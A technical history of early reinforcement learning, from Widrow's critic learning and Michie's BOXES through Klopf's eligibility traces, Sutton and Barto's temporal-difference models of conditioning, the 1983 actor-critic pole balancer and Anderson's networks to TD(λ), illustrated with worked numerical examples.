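Widrow returned to the subject in *Punish/Reward* (Widrow, Gupta and Maitra, 1973), using a method he had devised in the mid-1960s. The paper describes training a single adaptive threshold element to play blackjack without giving it the rules or the aim of the game. The program treated each of the element's decisions as correct after a win, and the opposite decision as correct after a loss. Widrow and his coauthors called this "learning with a critic", in contrast to learning with a teacher.

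Suppose the element draws a card when its weighted sum is positive and stops when it is negative. If the sum is 0.2, it draws. The desired output is then +1 if it wins the game, giving an error of 0.8, or −1 if it loses, giving an error of −1.2. The program can then apply the Widrow–Hoff rule as usual. Widrow and colleagues called the method "bootstrap adaptation", but its target is the element's own decision or the opposite, whereas bootstrapping in the sense used above takes a later prediction as the target.

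The element came close to the best known strategy, but the method has a weakness when even good decisions usually lose. Suppose drawing wins 40 per cent of games in some situation and stopping wins 30 per cent. The program punishes both decisions more often than it rewards them. While the element draws, the average desired output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which pushes it towards stopping. While it stops, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, which pushes it back towards drawing. With small steps, the element switches between the two and draws only about two thirds of the time, although it should always draw. Comparing the results with an expected win rate of 35 per cent could show that drawing did better than expected and stopping did worse.

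### Matchboxes and BOXES

In 1961 Donald Michie used about 300 matchboxes to build a machine that played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each box stood for one position, and Michie treated rotations and reflections of a position as the same. Each box held beads, with a different colour for each possible move, and the operator drew one at random to choose the machine's move. After a win, the operator returned each drawn bead to its box with three more of its colour. After a draw, the operator returned each with one more, and after a loss the operator kept the drawn beads out.

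The box for the opening move started with four beads of each colour, and boxes for later moves had three, two and finally one, so the same reward had a larger effect late in the game. In the opening box, which had three colours because of symmetry, a win raised the probability of the chosen move from 4/12 to 7/15, or from 33 to 47 per cent. In a box for the machine's fourth move with three squares left, a win raised it from 33 to 67 per cent, and a loss removed the move permanently. Michie assumed that the last moves usually affect the result most, which is a simple answer to the temporal credit-assignment problem.

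Michie and Roger Chambers (1968), in *BOXES: An Experiment in Adaptive Control*, used the same idea for a problem with continuous states. Their program kept a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. They divided the position and the angle into five ranges each and the two speeds into three each. This gave 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 cells, and the program treated all the states in a cell alike.

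Each cell has one setting, left or right, which it keeps until the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of the track. The program then looks at every time the system entered the cell during that attempt and counts the steps from that entry to the failure. For the action the cell used, it calculates

new total time = d × old total time + the sum of these times

new number of uses = d × old number of uses + the number of entries

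where d is slightly less than 1, so old attempts gradually lose their influence. For the other action it only multiplies both old figures by d.

Suppose a cell is set to "left", with a record of 200 steps over 4 uses, or 50 per use, while its record for "right" is 240 steps over 5 uses, or 48 per use. In the next attempt the system enters the cell at steps 20, 60 and 90, and the pole falls at step 100. The times from each entry to the fall are 80, 40 and 10 steps, a total of 130. With d = 0.9, chosen to make the effect easy to see, the record for "left" becomes 0.9 × 200 + 130 = 310 steps over 0.9 × 4 + 3 = 6.6 uses, or about 47 per use. The record for "right" still averages 48, so the cell changes to "right". The full program also mixes a target based on its overall performance into both averages, so that an action with only one or two bad results doesn't get a very low average.

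These averages estimate a value function in which every step before failure earns a reward of 1. But BOXES does not compare successive estimates. It can update them only after a failure, so the better it balances the pole, the less often it learns. A cell entered at step 20 also gets credit for all 80 remaining steps, even if good choices in other cells were responsible for most of them.

### Klopf's reward-seeking neurons

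A. Harry Klopf, a scientist with the US Air Force, proposed in 1972 that reward-seeking begins with single neurons. In Klopf's theory, which he set out at length in *The Hedonistic Neuron* (1982), a neuron treats excitation as pleasure and inhibition as pain, and adjusts its connections to get more excitation and less inhibition.

Most physiologists thought of organisms as seeking equilibrium, or *homeostasis*. Klopf argued that equilibrium is only a subgoal and that organisms try to keep certain variables at their maximum, which he called *heterostasis*. Error correction resembles homeostasis because it stops when the error reaches zero. A system that maximizes reward has no such stopping point, because it usually has no information about how much reward is possible. Barto, whose first research job was to assess Klopf's ideas, wrote that some of them did not hold up but that the difference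 between correcting errors and maximizing reward proved profound.

The consequences of a neuron's firing may take time to reach it, and by then its inputs have changed. Klopf therefore suggested that the synapses (connections between neurons) that help fire a neuron remain *eligible* for change for a short time. If excitation follows within that time, the eligible synapses become stronger. Minsky had used capacitors for much the same purpose in his 40 units, but Klopf made the idea part of a general theory of learning.

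Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, give the formula that they derived from this idea. Each input has an *eligibility trace* e, which the program updates at every step:

eₜ = βeₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)xₜ₋₁

Here xₜ₋₁ is the strength of the input at the previous step, and β, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the trace fades. This trace depends on the input alone, whereas Klopf's synapses became eligible only if the neuron fired.

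With β = 0.8, a tone that sounds during steps 1 and 2 and a light that flashes at step 4 leave these traces:

| Step | Tone | Light | Trace of tone | Trace of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

If a reward signal of 1 arrives at step 5 and the step size is 0.1, the tone's weight rises by 0.023 and the light's by 0.020. The tone gets slightly more credit, although it ended earlier, because it lasted twice as long. The program needs to store only one number per input, no matter how long the history is.

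### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Sutton and Barto tested their ideas against experiments on *classical conditioning*, the kind of learning Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs. For example, an experimenter repeatedly sounds a tone and then blows a puff of air at an animal's eye, which makes the animal blink. After enough repetitions, the animal blinks at the tone alone. The tone's *associative strength* measures how strongly it produces this response.

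Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972) proposed that the strength of every cue present in a trial changes by

α × (λ − total strength of all the cues present)

where α is a step size and λ is the strength that the puff can support, or 0 if there is no puff. Sutton and Barto noticed in 1981 that this is almost exactly the Widrow–Hoff rule, with λ as the desired output.

The rule explains a result called *blocking*. Suppose λ is 1 and the tone has already reached a strength of 1. If the experimenter adds a light and keeps the same puff, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the light gains no strength. If the puff still follows the tone alone but not the tone and light together, the light's strength falls towards −1. The light becomes an *inhibitor*, a cue that suppresses the blink.

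But the rule makes only one change per trial, so it gives the same result whether the tone comes a fifth of a second or two seconds before the puff. In animals, this interval has a large effect on learning.

### Why the models compare successive predictions

The Rescorla–Wagner rule would weaken correct early predictions if it were applied at every moment instead of once per trial. Suppose a fully trained tone begins half a second before the puff. When the tone begins, the total strength is 1 and there is no puff, so the error is 0 − 1 = −1 and the rule weakens the tone.

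Sutton and Barto's 1981 model avoids this by comparing the unit's output with its own output one step earlier:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + c(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)eᵢ

Here y is the weighted sum of all the inputs, including the puff, which has a fixed positive weight. While the tone continues, y stays the same and no weight changes. When the puff begins, y rises, and any cue with a trace gains strength. The start of a trained tone also raises y, so the tone can strengthen a light that came before it, even in trials without a puff. Psychologists call this *second-order conditioning*, and it resembles the secondary reinforcement in Minsky's thesis. The tone does not strengthen itself, because its trace is still zero when it begins.

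The model also made a surprising prediction, which Sutton and Barto did not notice at first. If an experimenter adds an earlier cue to a trained one, the trained cue should lose strength, even though the puff still follows it. Blocking would suggest instead that the trained cue should prevent learning about the new one. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham later ran the experiment and found that the trained cue did lose strength.

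The end of the puff lowers y just as much as its beginning raised it, which causes a serious fault when the puff is short. The fault did not appear in Sutton and Barto's 1981 simulations because they used very long puffs, and all the traces had faded by the time the puff ended. Moore and colleagues showed in 1986 that with shorter puffs, a tone that ended when the puff did gained no strength at any interval.

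A short example shows why. Suppose an untrained tone lasts from step 1 to step 5 and a puff of strength 1 comes during steps 4 and 5. With β = 0.8, the signals that change the tone's weight are:

| Step | Trace of tone | Change in output (1981) | Strength of puff (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.67 | −1 | 0 |

Under the 1981 model, ignoring small effects within the trial, the weight changes in proportion to 0.49 − 0.67 = −0.18, so the tone becomes slightly inhibitory. The last column shows Sutton and Barto's 1987 model, in which the puff acts as a reward for as long as it lasts. The total is then 0.49 + 0.59 = 1.08, and the tone gains strength.

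### The temporal-difference model

In the 1987 model, the unit predicts the total strength of all future puffs, each discounted by a factor of γ for every step of delay. An animal does not know where the experimenter's trials begin and end, so the sum has no fixed end point. Discounting fits the finding that animals learn more about a cue when the puff follows it closely.

Let Pₜ be the prediction at step t, and rₜ the strength of the puff. By the Bellman equation, the previous prediction, Pₜ₋₁, should equal the average of rₜ + γPₜ, so the error is

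δₜ = rₜ + γPₜ − Pₜ₋₁

and each weight changes by c × δₜ × eᵢ. This is the same discrepancy that Witten used, with puffs as rewards and traces to spread the correction over earlier inputs. Sutton and Barto calculate both predictions with the current weights, so the model also has Samuel's safeguard against false errors caused by a recent adjustment. The prediction is a weighted sum of the cues, but the model replaces any negative sum with zero. This lets it reproduce the finding that an inhibitor keeps its strength when the experimenter later presents it alone.

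The simulations used γ = 0.95 and β = 0.8, with each step representing a twentieth of a second. The three models differ mainly on effects that depend on timing:

| Effect in animals | Rescorla–Wagner | 1981 model | 1987 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained cue blocks a new one presented with it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning depends on the interval before the puff | No | Only with long puffs | Yes |
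| An earlier cue weakens a trained later one | No | Yes, to zero | Yes, partly |
| A cue gains strength from a trained cue that follows it | No | Yes | Yes |

The 1987 model also explains why a second cue helps an animal learn about a distant one. If a tone ends well before the puff, its trace has partly faded when the puff arrives. If a light fills the gap, the light's association with the puff forms first. The prediction then rises when the light begins, and this rise strengthens the tone's association because the tone's trace is still fresh. In the simulation, the tone's association grew faster and ended up stronger when the light was present.

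Sutton and Barto chose β and γ to match the effect of the interval on rabbits' eye responses, so the close fit to that curve is partly a result of that choice. The result of Kehoe and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the 1981 model implied it before anyone had done the experiment. The trained cue in the experiment also kept some of its strength, as the 1987 model predicts. With γ below 1, the correct prediction rises as the puff gets nearer, so the trained cue, which comes later, still adds to the prediction.

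When an untrained cue and a trained one begin and end together without a puff, animals learn to respond to the untrained cue, but the model makes it inhibitory. The trained cue has a reinforcing effect when it begins, but the untrained cue has no trace yet. When the trained cue ends, it has a negative effect, and by then the untrained cue's trace is strong. Sutton and Barto suggested that animals may associate the untrained cue with the trained one instead of directly with the puff, which was outside the scope of their model. Some experimental evidence supported this, since removing the response to the trained cue also removed the response to the untrained one.

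In these experiments the puff comes whether or not the animal blinks, so the model only has to predict. A controller also has to learn which actions to take. Sutton and Barto describe the 1987 model as a minor variant of the critic in the 1983 pole-balancing system. That critic sent its error signal to a second unit, which chose the pushes.

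## The actor and critic of 1983 and their extension to multilayer networks

BOXES learned to balance a pole only from its failures. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) gave the same task to two neuron-like units, an actor and a critic. The actor chose the pushes, while the critic predicted failure and sent the actor a signal at every step. Barto and his colleagues argued that a single unit inside a larger network faces a learning problem at least as difficult as this one, so they were testing a possible component of networks as well as a controller.

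### The pole and the cart

A cart runs along a straight track 4.8 metres long, carrying a pole on a hinge. Fifty times a second, the controller must push the cart left or right with a fixed force of 10 newtons. The state has the same four variables as in BOXES. A trial ends in failure when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart reaches an end of the track.

The controller has no equations for the cart and the pole. The reward r is −1 at a failure and 0 otherwise, so it does not identify which push was the mistake. The pole also falls quickly. In the version of the simulation that Anderson later published, with a one-metre pole, pushing steadily in one direction from rest ends the trial on the ninth step, after less than a fifth of a second.

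The 1983 system did not use the four numbers directly. A decoder assigned each state to one of 162 cells:

| Variable | Boundaries between ranges | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | −0.8 and +0.8 m | 3 |
| Cart speed | −0.5 and +0.5 m/s | 3 |
| Pole angle | −6, −1, 0, +1 and +6 degrees | 6 |
| Angular speed | −50 and +50 degrees/s | 3 |

The product of the last column is 162. Both units receive 162 inputs, x₁ to x₁₆₂. The input for the current cell is 1 and all the others are 0.

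This division gave the learning system a good deal of knowledge about the task, because the designers had already decided which states were similar enough to share an action. They put a boundary where the pole passes the vertical, because the better push usually changes there, and they made the ranges narrowest around that point. The system only had to find one push and one prediction for each cell.

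### The equations of the two units

Barto, Sutton and Anderson called the critic the *adaptive critic element*. It has a weight vᵢ for each cell, and its prediction at step t is

p(t) = v₁x₁(t) + v₂x₂(t) + … + v₁₆₂x₁₆₂(t)

Since only one input is 1, p(t) is simply the weight of the current cell. The critic then calculates the temporal-difference error, written r̂:

r̂(t) = r(t) + γp(t) − p(t−1)

where γ is the discount factor. After a failure the system is in no cell, so all the inputs are 0 and p(t) is 0. The critic changes its weights by

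new vᵢ = old vᵢ + βr̂(t)x̄ᵢ(t)

where β is a step size and x̄ᵢ is a fading trace of visits to cell i:

x̄ᵢ(t+1) = λx̄ᵢ(t) + (1 − λ)xᵢ(t)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly this trace fades.

The actor, or *associative search element*, has its own weight wᵢ for each cell. It adds a small random number to the weighted sum of its inputs. If the result is zero or more, its output y is +1 and it pushes right. Otherwise y is −1 and it pushes left. Its weights change by

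new wᵢ = old wᵢ + αr̂(t)eᵢ(t)

where α is the actor's step size. Its trace e also records the direction of the push:

eᵢ(t+1) = deᵢ(t) + (1 − d)y(t)xᵢ(t)

where the constant d sets how slowly the trace fades. A right push leaves a positive trace and a left push a negative one, so a positive r̂ makes the actor more likely to repeat its recent pushes, and a negative r̂ makes it less likely. The critic's trace leaves out y because the critic has to predict what follows a cell, whichever push the actor made there.

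The random number makes the actor try different pushes, so it can improve them without the model that Werbos's HDP needs.

### One failure, and the trial after it

Suppose all the weights are 0 at first, and the actor happens to push right in cells A, B and C. The pole then falls to the left. (A real fall takes more steps.) Let γ = 0.95, λ = 0.8, d = 0.9, β = 0.5 and α = 1. Until the failure every prediction and reward is 0, so nothing changes. At the failure r̂ = −1 + 0 − 0 = −1, and all three cells still have traces:

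| Cell | Actor's trace | Actor's new weight | Critic's trace | Critic's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.081 | −0.081 | 0.128 | −0.064 |
| B | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.160 | −0.080 |
| C | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0.200 | −0.100 |

If the random numbers are small, the actor will now push left in these cells. The critic's weights have become mild predictions of failure, strongest for the cell where the trial ended.

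After a failure, the traces return to zero but the weights keep their values. The second trial starts in A. The actor pushes left this time, and the system enters a new cell, D, whose prediction is still 0. The error is 0.95 × 0 − (−0.064) = +0.064, so the actor's weight for A moves from −0.081 to −0.087, which makes a left push there more likely.

In D the actor pushes right, and the system enters C. The error is now 0.95 × (−0.1) − 0 = −0.095. Because of the critic, the actor is already learning to avoid the push that led to C, even though the pole is still up and the reward is 0. The critic's prediction for D also falls, from 0 to −0.0095, so future moves into D will count as slightly bad.

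In C the actor pushes left because of its new weight, and the system returns to D. The error is 0.95 × (−0.0095) − (−0.1) = +0.091, which strengthens the left push in C. Without the critic, the actor would have received 0 at all three of these steps, because the only reward in the task is the −1 for failure.

The example also shows a typical flaw of traces. The right push in D still has a trace of 0.09 when the system recovers from C, so it gets some credit for the recovery, which cancels most of its punishment. The system needs repeated visits to correct such errors.

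With γ at 0.95, the correct prediction is −1 for a cell one step before a certain failure, −0.63 ten steps before it and −0.08 fifty steps before it. A well-trained critic can therefore signal a failure about a second ahead, early enough for the actor to correct most falls.

### Comparison with BOXES

Barto, Sutton and Anderson ran both methods ten times, ending each run after 100 trials or 500,000 steps. Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, report that after about 100 trials, BOXES balanced the pole for an average of about 4,000 steps, or 80 seconds. The actor and critic reached more than 60,000 steps, or 20 minutes, before the hundredth trial. Michie and Chambers's original program had once reached 72,000 steps, but only after 600 trials.

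Politis and Licata say that BOXES progressed slowly because it learned only when it failed. The critic, by contrast, produces errors whenever the system moves between cells with different predictions, even if the pole rarely falls.

They also simulated the actor and critic independently, at a research institute in Michigan that hoped to use the method to focus radar images. In a typical run, their system passed 10,000 steps in its 28th trial, but they used a pole ten metres long, which falls much more slowly than a short one. They reported finding an error in the University of Massachusetts program, and wrote that after they corrected it, a pole of 0.25 metres reached the limit within a single sampling interval.

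That account is hard to reconcile with the equations Anderson published in 1987, in which a steady push from rest tips a pole of that length by 12 degrees in about five steps of 0.02 seconds each. Later results with a one-metre pole also show that the method did not depend on a ten-metre one. CODECHECK (2020), a project in which reviewers rerun the code behind published papers, issued a certificate for the 1983 paper.

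### Changing the task

Two years later, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, used the same learning system to test whether a solution to one task would help with another. They counted the failures before the pole stayed up for 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes.

| Final task | Failures when learning it directly | Failures when learning easier tasks first |
|---|---|---|
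| Pole of ten times the mass | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and heavy | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Track of 2 m instead of 4.8 m | More than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |

Starting with an easier task reduced the total number of failures for the short pole and the short track, but not for the heavy pole. A controller that could balance the light pole adapted quickly to the heavy one, but the two stages together took slightly longer than training directly on the heavy pole. Prior training would still have helped if the pole had become heavier during use.

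The system could also adapt to a new goal. Selfridge and colleagues added a penalty, a tenth as large as the one for failure, whenever the pole was within one degree of vertical. The share of time the pole spent in that range fell from 22 to 8 per cent, although nobody told the system how to balance a leaning pole. A larger penalty reduced the time further but caused more failures, because the penalty for failure was now smaller by comparison.

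All these results came from simulations. Hu and Fellman (1994) later built a pole-and-cart balancer in hardware and used it to test a modified version of the method. The modification reduced computation time twelvefold, but this does not show that the pole stayed up longer.

### Sutton's thesis and the Adaptive Heuristic Critic

The comparison with BOXES tested the whole system on a single task, so it could not show which parts of the learning rule caused the improvement. Sutton's *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984) studied the rules more systematically, comparing new ones with older ones from mathematical psychology, the theory of learning automata, Samuel's program and BOXES. The tasks ranged from choosing between two actions with immediate reward to pole balancing, and Sutton designed them to present particular difficulties separately before combining them.

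One difficulty is unbalanced reward. Suppose action 1 brings a reward of 1 in 90 per cent of cases and action 2 in 80 per cent. If every reward makes an action more likely, a learner that tries action 2 first will strengthen it most of the time and may never learn that action 1 is better. Sutton's remedy was *reinforcement comparison*, in which the learning signal is the reward received minus the reward expected. If the expected reward is 0.85, the signal averages +0.05 for action 1 and −0.05 for action 2. *Associative Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper on efficient learning rules, still lists Sutton's comparison methods among the good algorithms for the problems it considers.

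Pole balancing is an extreme case of unbalanced reward, because the only nonzero reward is a punishment, and that punishment is delayed. The critic's learning rule, which the thesis called the *Adaptive Heuristic Critic* (AHC), deals with both problems. Subtracting p(t−1) compares the result of a push with the critic's prediction, and adding γp(t) includes the predicted effects that have not yet happened.

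Sutton also adapted Samuel's rule to tasks with rewards and found that the AHC performed better than this adapted version in simulations. These simulations did not include Samuel's checkers program itself. In 1988 Sutton classed the AHC as a temporal-difference method.

The 1983 equations lack Samuel's safeguard because they compute p(t−1) with the critic's weights before the latest update and p(t) with the weights after it. Anderson, who cites the thesis on this point, computed both predictions with the same weights.

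The thesis did not deal with how a system could find its own features. In pole balancing, that meant learning without the 162 cells.

### Anderson's two networks

Anderson had worked on this problem since at least 1982, the year of his report on generating features in a layered network (listed in the University of Massachusetts' *ALL Publications, 1978-1993*). In *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (1986), Anderson first compared methods for training hidden units. One test was the multiplexer task, in which some inputs determine which of the other inputs the network should copy. Backpropagation and then-recent reinforcement-learning methods did much better than older ones.

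The thesis then combined three methods. The AHC provided the critic's error, backpropagation distributed that error among the critic's hidden units, and a reinforcement-learning rule trained the actor.

In 1987 Anderson, in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, described the pole-balancing version in detail. The actor and critic are separate networks. Each receives the four state variables, scaled to similar sizes, and a constant input of 0.5. Each has five hidden units, and its output unit receives both the hidden units' outputs and the original inputs. The critic's prediction is

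v = b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅ + c₁y₁ + … + c₅y₅

where x₁ to x₅ are the inputs, y₁ to y₅ are the outputs of the hidden units, and the b's and c's are weights. Hidden unit i calculates

yᵢ = g(aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢ₅x₅), with g(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The function g turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The critic has 35 weights, 25 into its hidden units and 10 into its output, compared with 162 in the 1983 critic.

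For the output unit, the update is the Widrow–Hoff rule with the temporal-difference error r̂ in place of the operator's error. For a weight aᵢⱼ into a hidden unit, the change is

step size × r̂ × yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) × (sign of cᵢ) × xⱼ

The factor yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) is the slope of g. Exact backpropagation would multiply by cᵢ itself, whereas Anderson used only its sign.

The actor's output is p, the probability of pushing right, and q is 1 if it pushes right and 0 if it pushes left. The changes to its output weights are proportional to r̂(q − p). If p is 0.9, q − p is 0.1 for a right push and −0.9 for a left push, so the less likely push changes the weights nine times as much for the same r̂. Anderson noted that Sutton had found this helpful for telling similar inputs apart. The actor's hidden units learn by the same method as the critic's, with r̂(q − p) as the error.

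The 1983 critic computed its prediction as a weighted sum over cells, but it worked like a table because each weight affected the prediction for only one cell. Anderson's critic was a true approximator, in which changing one weight changed the predictions for many states, including states it had never visited. This allowed it to generalize from few visits, but an update that corrected one prediction could also make another worse.

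### What the hidden units contributed

Anderson tried about 30 sets of step sizes and other constants for each version, then ran the best set ten times for 500,000 steps. Trials started from random states.

| Method | Average failures per run | Average steps per trial at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Random pushes | 40,000 | 12 |
| Networks without hidden units | 27,000 | 16 |
| Networks with hidden units | 8,000 | 120,000 |

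The last figure equals 40 minutes at 50 steps a second, although Anderson's paper gives about 24 minutes. The networks without hidden units did hardly better than chance.

The reason lies mainly in the critic. Within 12 degrees of vertical, a weighted sum of the state variables is enough for the actor to choose successful pushes. But the critic's evaluation must be high when the pole is steady and low when it is falling in either direction. A weighted sum can't do this, because if it decreases as the pole falls one way, it increases as the pole falls the other way.

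A single hidden unit can solve this problem. Anderson found one in the critic that responded when the pole's angle and angular speed were both large, which he paraphrased as "the pole is falling to the right". It raised the evaluation, while the direct connections from the inputs lowered it as the pole tipped right. With invented numbers, the combination works like this:

| | Falling left | Steady | Falling right |
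|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connections | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Hidden unit | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Evaluation | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The evaluation formed a ridge, with lower values on both sides, and shifted correctly with the cart's position and speed.

Anderson also examined one of the actor's hidden units and found that it had no significant effect on the pushes by the end of the run. He suggested that it might have helped early on, before the direct connections took over its function. By the end, the actor chose the same push almost every time in most states. When the cart was near the right end of the track, the actor balanced the pole slightly to the left of vertical, which required more left pushes and brought the cart back towards the middle.

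### The cost in trials, and a puzzle

The networks needed about 8,000 failures, while the 1983 design with cells typically needed about 70 to reach 10,000 steps. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The networks improved little during the first 5,000 trials because they had to form useful features before the critic's errors could guide the actor.

Replacing the cells caused only part of this slowdown. Anderson had also deliberately shifted the inputs, so that zero no longer meant an upright pole in the middle of the track, to test learning with a poorly suited description of the state. With unshifted inputs, learning to push right when the pole leans right would automatically have taught the actor to push left when it leans left. His networks also had no eligibility traces. Each error changed the prediction and the push only for the preceding state, so the effect of a failure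 had to pass back through the predictions one step at a time. He listed averages of past inputs as one way to speed up learning.

The 1983 figures do not include the work of choosing the cells. Anderson's experiment showed that the critic could learn a suitable representation from the temporal-difference error alone, but only after too many falls to be practical with a real pole, which somebody would have to set upright each time.

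The thesis also applied the method to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks of different sizes on three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks there are 27 arrangements, and the shortest solution takes seven moves.

As in balancing, the result comes late in the puzzle, so a single move rarely shows whether it was right. But the puzzle's states are discrete arrangements instead of physical quantities, and each one allows two or three legal moves, so the actor's choice between left and right was no longer enough. Anderson reported that the combined system learned this task too, and described the required changes as minor.

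## The TD(λ) algorithm in Sutton's 1988 paper

Temporal-difference methods had performed well for years, but researchers had only studied them inside larger systems that also chose actions. Sutton thought this was why nobody had explained how the methods worked. In the pole-balancing systems, for example, the critic learned to predict failure while the actor kept changing how the cart behaved. If such a system learned slowly, it was hard to tell which part was causing the problem.

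In Sutton's 1988 paper, the learner observes a process and predicts how it will turn out, but takes no actions. The prediction need not concern reward or success. The same method can learn to predict who will win a game or how many pieces will be left at the end.

Without actions, there is no policy to change, so the correct prediction for each state stays the same while the program learns. One can then ask whether a method reaches that prediction and how quickly. Sutton also focused on predictions computed as weighted sums, where the differences from older learning methods are easiest to see.

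### Single-step and multi-step prediction

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of rain on Saturday each day from Monday to Friday. The estimate is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. A conventional method waits until Saturday and then compares all five estimates with the weather. A temporal-difference method can raise its estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's estimate is available.

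Sutton calls this a *multi-step* problem. The forecaster learns whether Monday's estimate was right only after several days, but relevant evidence arrives each day. Predicting only the next day's weather would be a *single-step* problem, because the answer would arrive all at once. In that case, temporal-difference methods are the same as conventional ones, because both compare the prediction directly with the outcome.

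Sutton argued that most real prediction problems have many steps. Forecasters update their election predictions with each new poll, and a baseball batter keeps reassessing the pitch while the ball is in the air. Researchers usually trained speech recognizers on isolated, labelled patterns, but listeners hear a word gradually and revise their guesses as they go.

### From the final error to successive changes

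Let x₁, x₂, …, xₘ be the observations in one sequence and z the outcome, such as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. Each xₜ is a list of features, and the prediction Pₜ is their weighted sum. The conventional approach is supervised learning, which here means pairing every observation with the final outcome. Under the Widrow–Hoff rule, the weight changes due to step t are

α × (z − Pₜ) × xₜ

where each weight uses its own feature from the list. The program adds up these changes for all the steps and applies the total at the end of the sequence. Until then it has to store every observation, because z is unknown.

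Sutton avoided this by writing each final error as a sum of changes in prediction:

z − Pₜ = (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) + (Pₜ₊₂ − Pₜ₊₁) + … + (z − Pₘ)

All the intermediate predictions cancel. Suppose the estimates from Monday to Friday are 0.50, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and it does rain on Saturday. The five errors then break up as follows:

| Estimate made on | Change by Tue | By Wed | By Thu | By Fri | By Sat | Final error |
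|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
| Tuesday | | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.25 |
| Wednesday | | | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.40 |
| Thursday | | | | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Friday | | | | | +0.10 | 0.10 |

The Widrow–Hoff rule needs the totals of the rows, which nobody knows before Saturday. But each column is complete as soon as its change has happened. On Wednesday the estimate falls by 0.15, and this fall is part of the errors for Monday and Tuesday. The program can therefore calculate its share of the weight changes at once, as α × (−0.15) × (x₁ + x₂). In general, the weight changes calculated when Pₜ₊₁ becomes known are

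α × (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ)

with the outcome z taking the place of Pₘ₊₁ at the last step. Sutton called this procedure TD(1). Adding the table by columns gives the same total as adding it by rows, so TD(1) changes the weights by exactly as much as the Widrow–Hoff rule over a whole sequence. This assumes that the program keeps the weights fixed until the sequence ends.

With TD(1), the program only has to remember the latest prediction and a running sum of the features. For a sequence of 1,000 steps with 100 features each, the running sum takes 100 numbers, while storing every observation takes 100,000. TD(1) needs slightly more arithmetic in total but spreads it evenly over the steps. Sutton estimated that in many cases it needs only 1/M of the memory and speed required when the observations are stored, where M is the greatest possible length of a sequence.

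Sutton acknowledges in a footnote that the same memory saving is possible without temporal differences. For example, a program could keep running totals of xₜ and of Pₜ × xₜ. When z arrived, it would multiply the first total by z, subtract the second and multiply the result by α. The advantage unique to TD(1) is that it can also change the weights during the sequence, before the outcome is known.

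### The parameter λ

When a prediction changes, TD(1) corrects all the earlier predictions in the sequence equally. Sutton generalized it by giving more recent predictions larger corrections. A prediction made k steps before the latest one gets a correction multiplied by λᵏ, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. This is TD(λ):

weight changes at step t = α × (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × eₜ

eₜ = xₜ + λxₜ₋₁ + λ²xₜ₋₂ + … + λᵗ⁻¹x₁

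The sum eₜ is an eligibility trace, of the same form as the trace in the 1983 critic apart from a constant factor. The program does not have to recalculate the sum from the beginning at every step, because

eₜ = λeₜ₋₁ + xₜ

with e₀ = 0. Sutton noted that credit could fade in other ways, but this one needs only a single number per feature. A rule that gave equal credit to the last ten steps, for instance, would have to remember ten sets of features in order to drop the oldest.

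With λ = 1 nothing fades, and the trace is the running sum of TD(1). With λ = 0 the trace is just the latest observation, which gives TD(0):

weight changes at step t = α × (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × xₜ

TD(0) is the Widrow–Hoff rule with the next prediction in place of the outcome. For any λ below 1, TD(λ) changes the weights differently from any supervised method.

### One walk, three values of λ

Sutton tested these methods on random walks along a line of seven states, A to G. Each walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A or G. The outcome is 0 at A and 1 at G, so the correct prediction for a state is the probability of ending at G from there. Each of the five inner states has its own feature, so the weight on that feature is the prediction for the state.

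Suppose every prediction starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the walk is D, C, D, E, F, G. The first four moves lead from one prediction of 0.5 to another, so no prediction changes. On the last move the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each state's prediction rises by its trace times 0.05, which is the step size times the error.

With λ = 0.5, the trace for D is 1 after the first visit and 0.5 while the walk is in C. The second visit raises it to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and it then halves twice, to 0.3125. The results for the three methods are:

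| State | Steps at which the walk visited it | TD(0) | TD(0.5) | TD(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | +0.006 | +0.05 |
| D | 1 and 3 | 0 | +0.016 | +0.10 |
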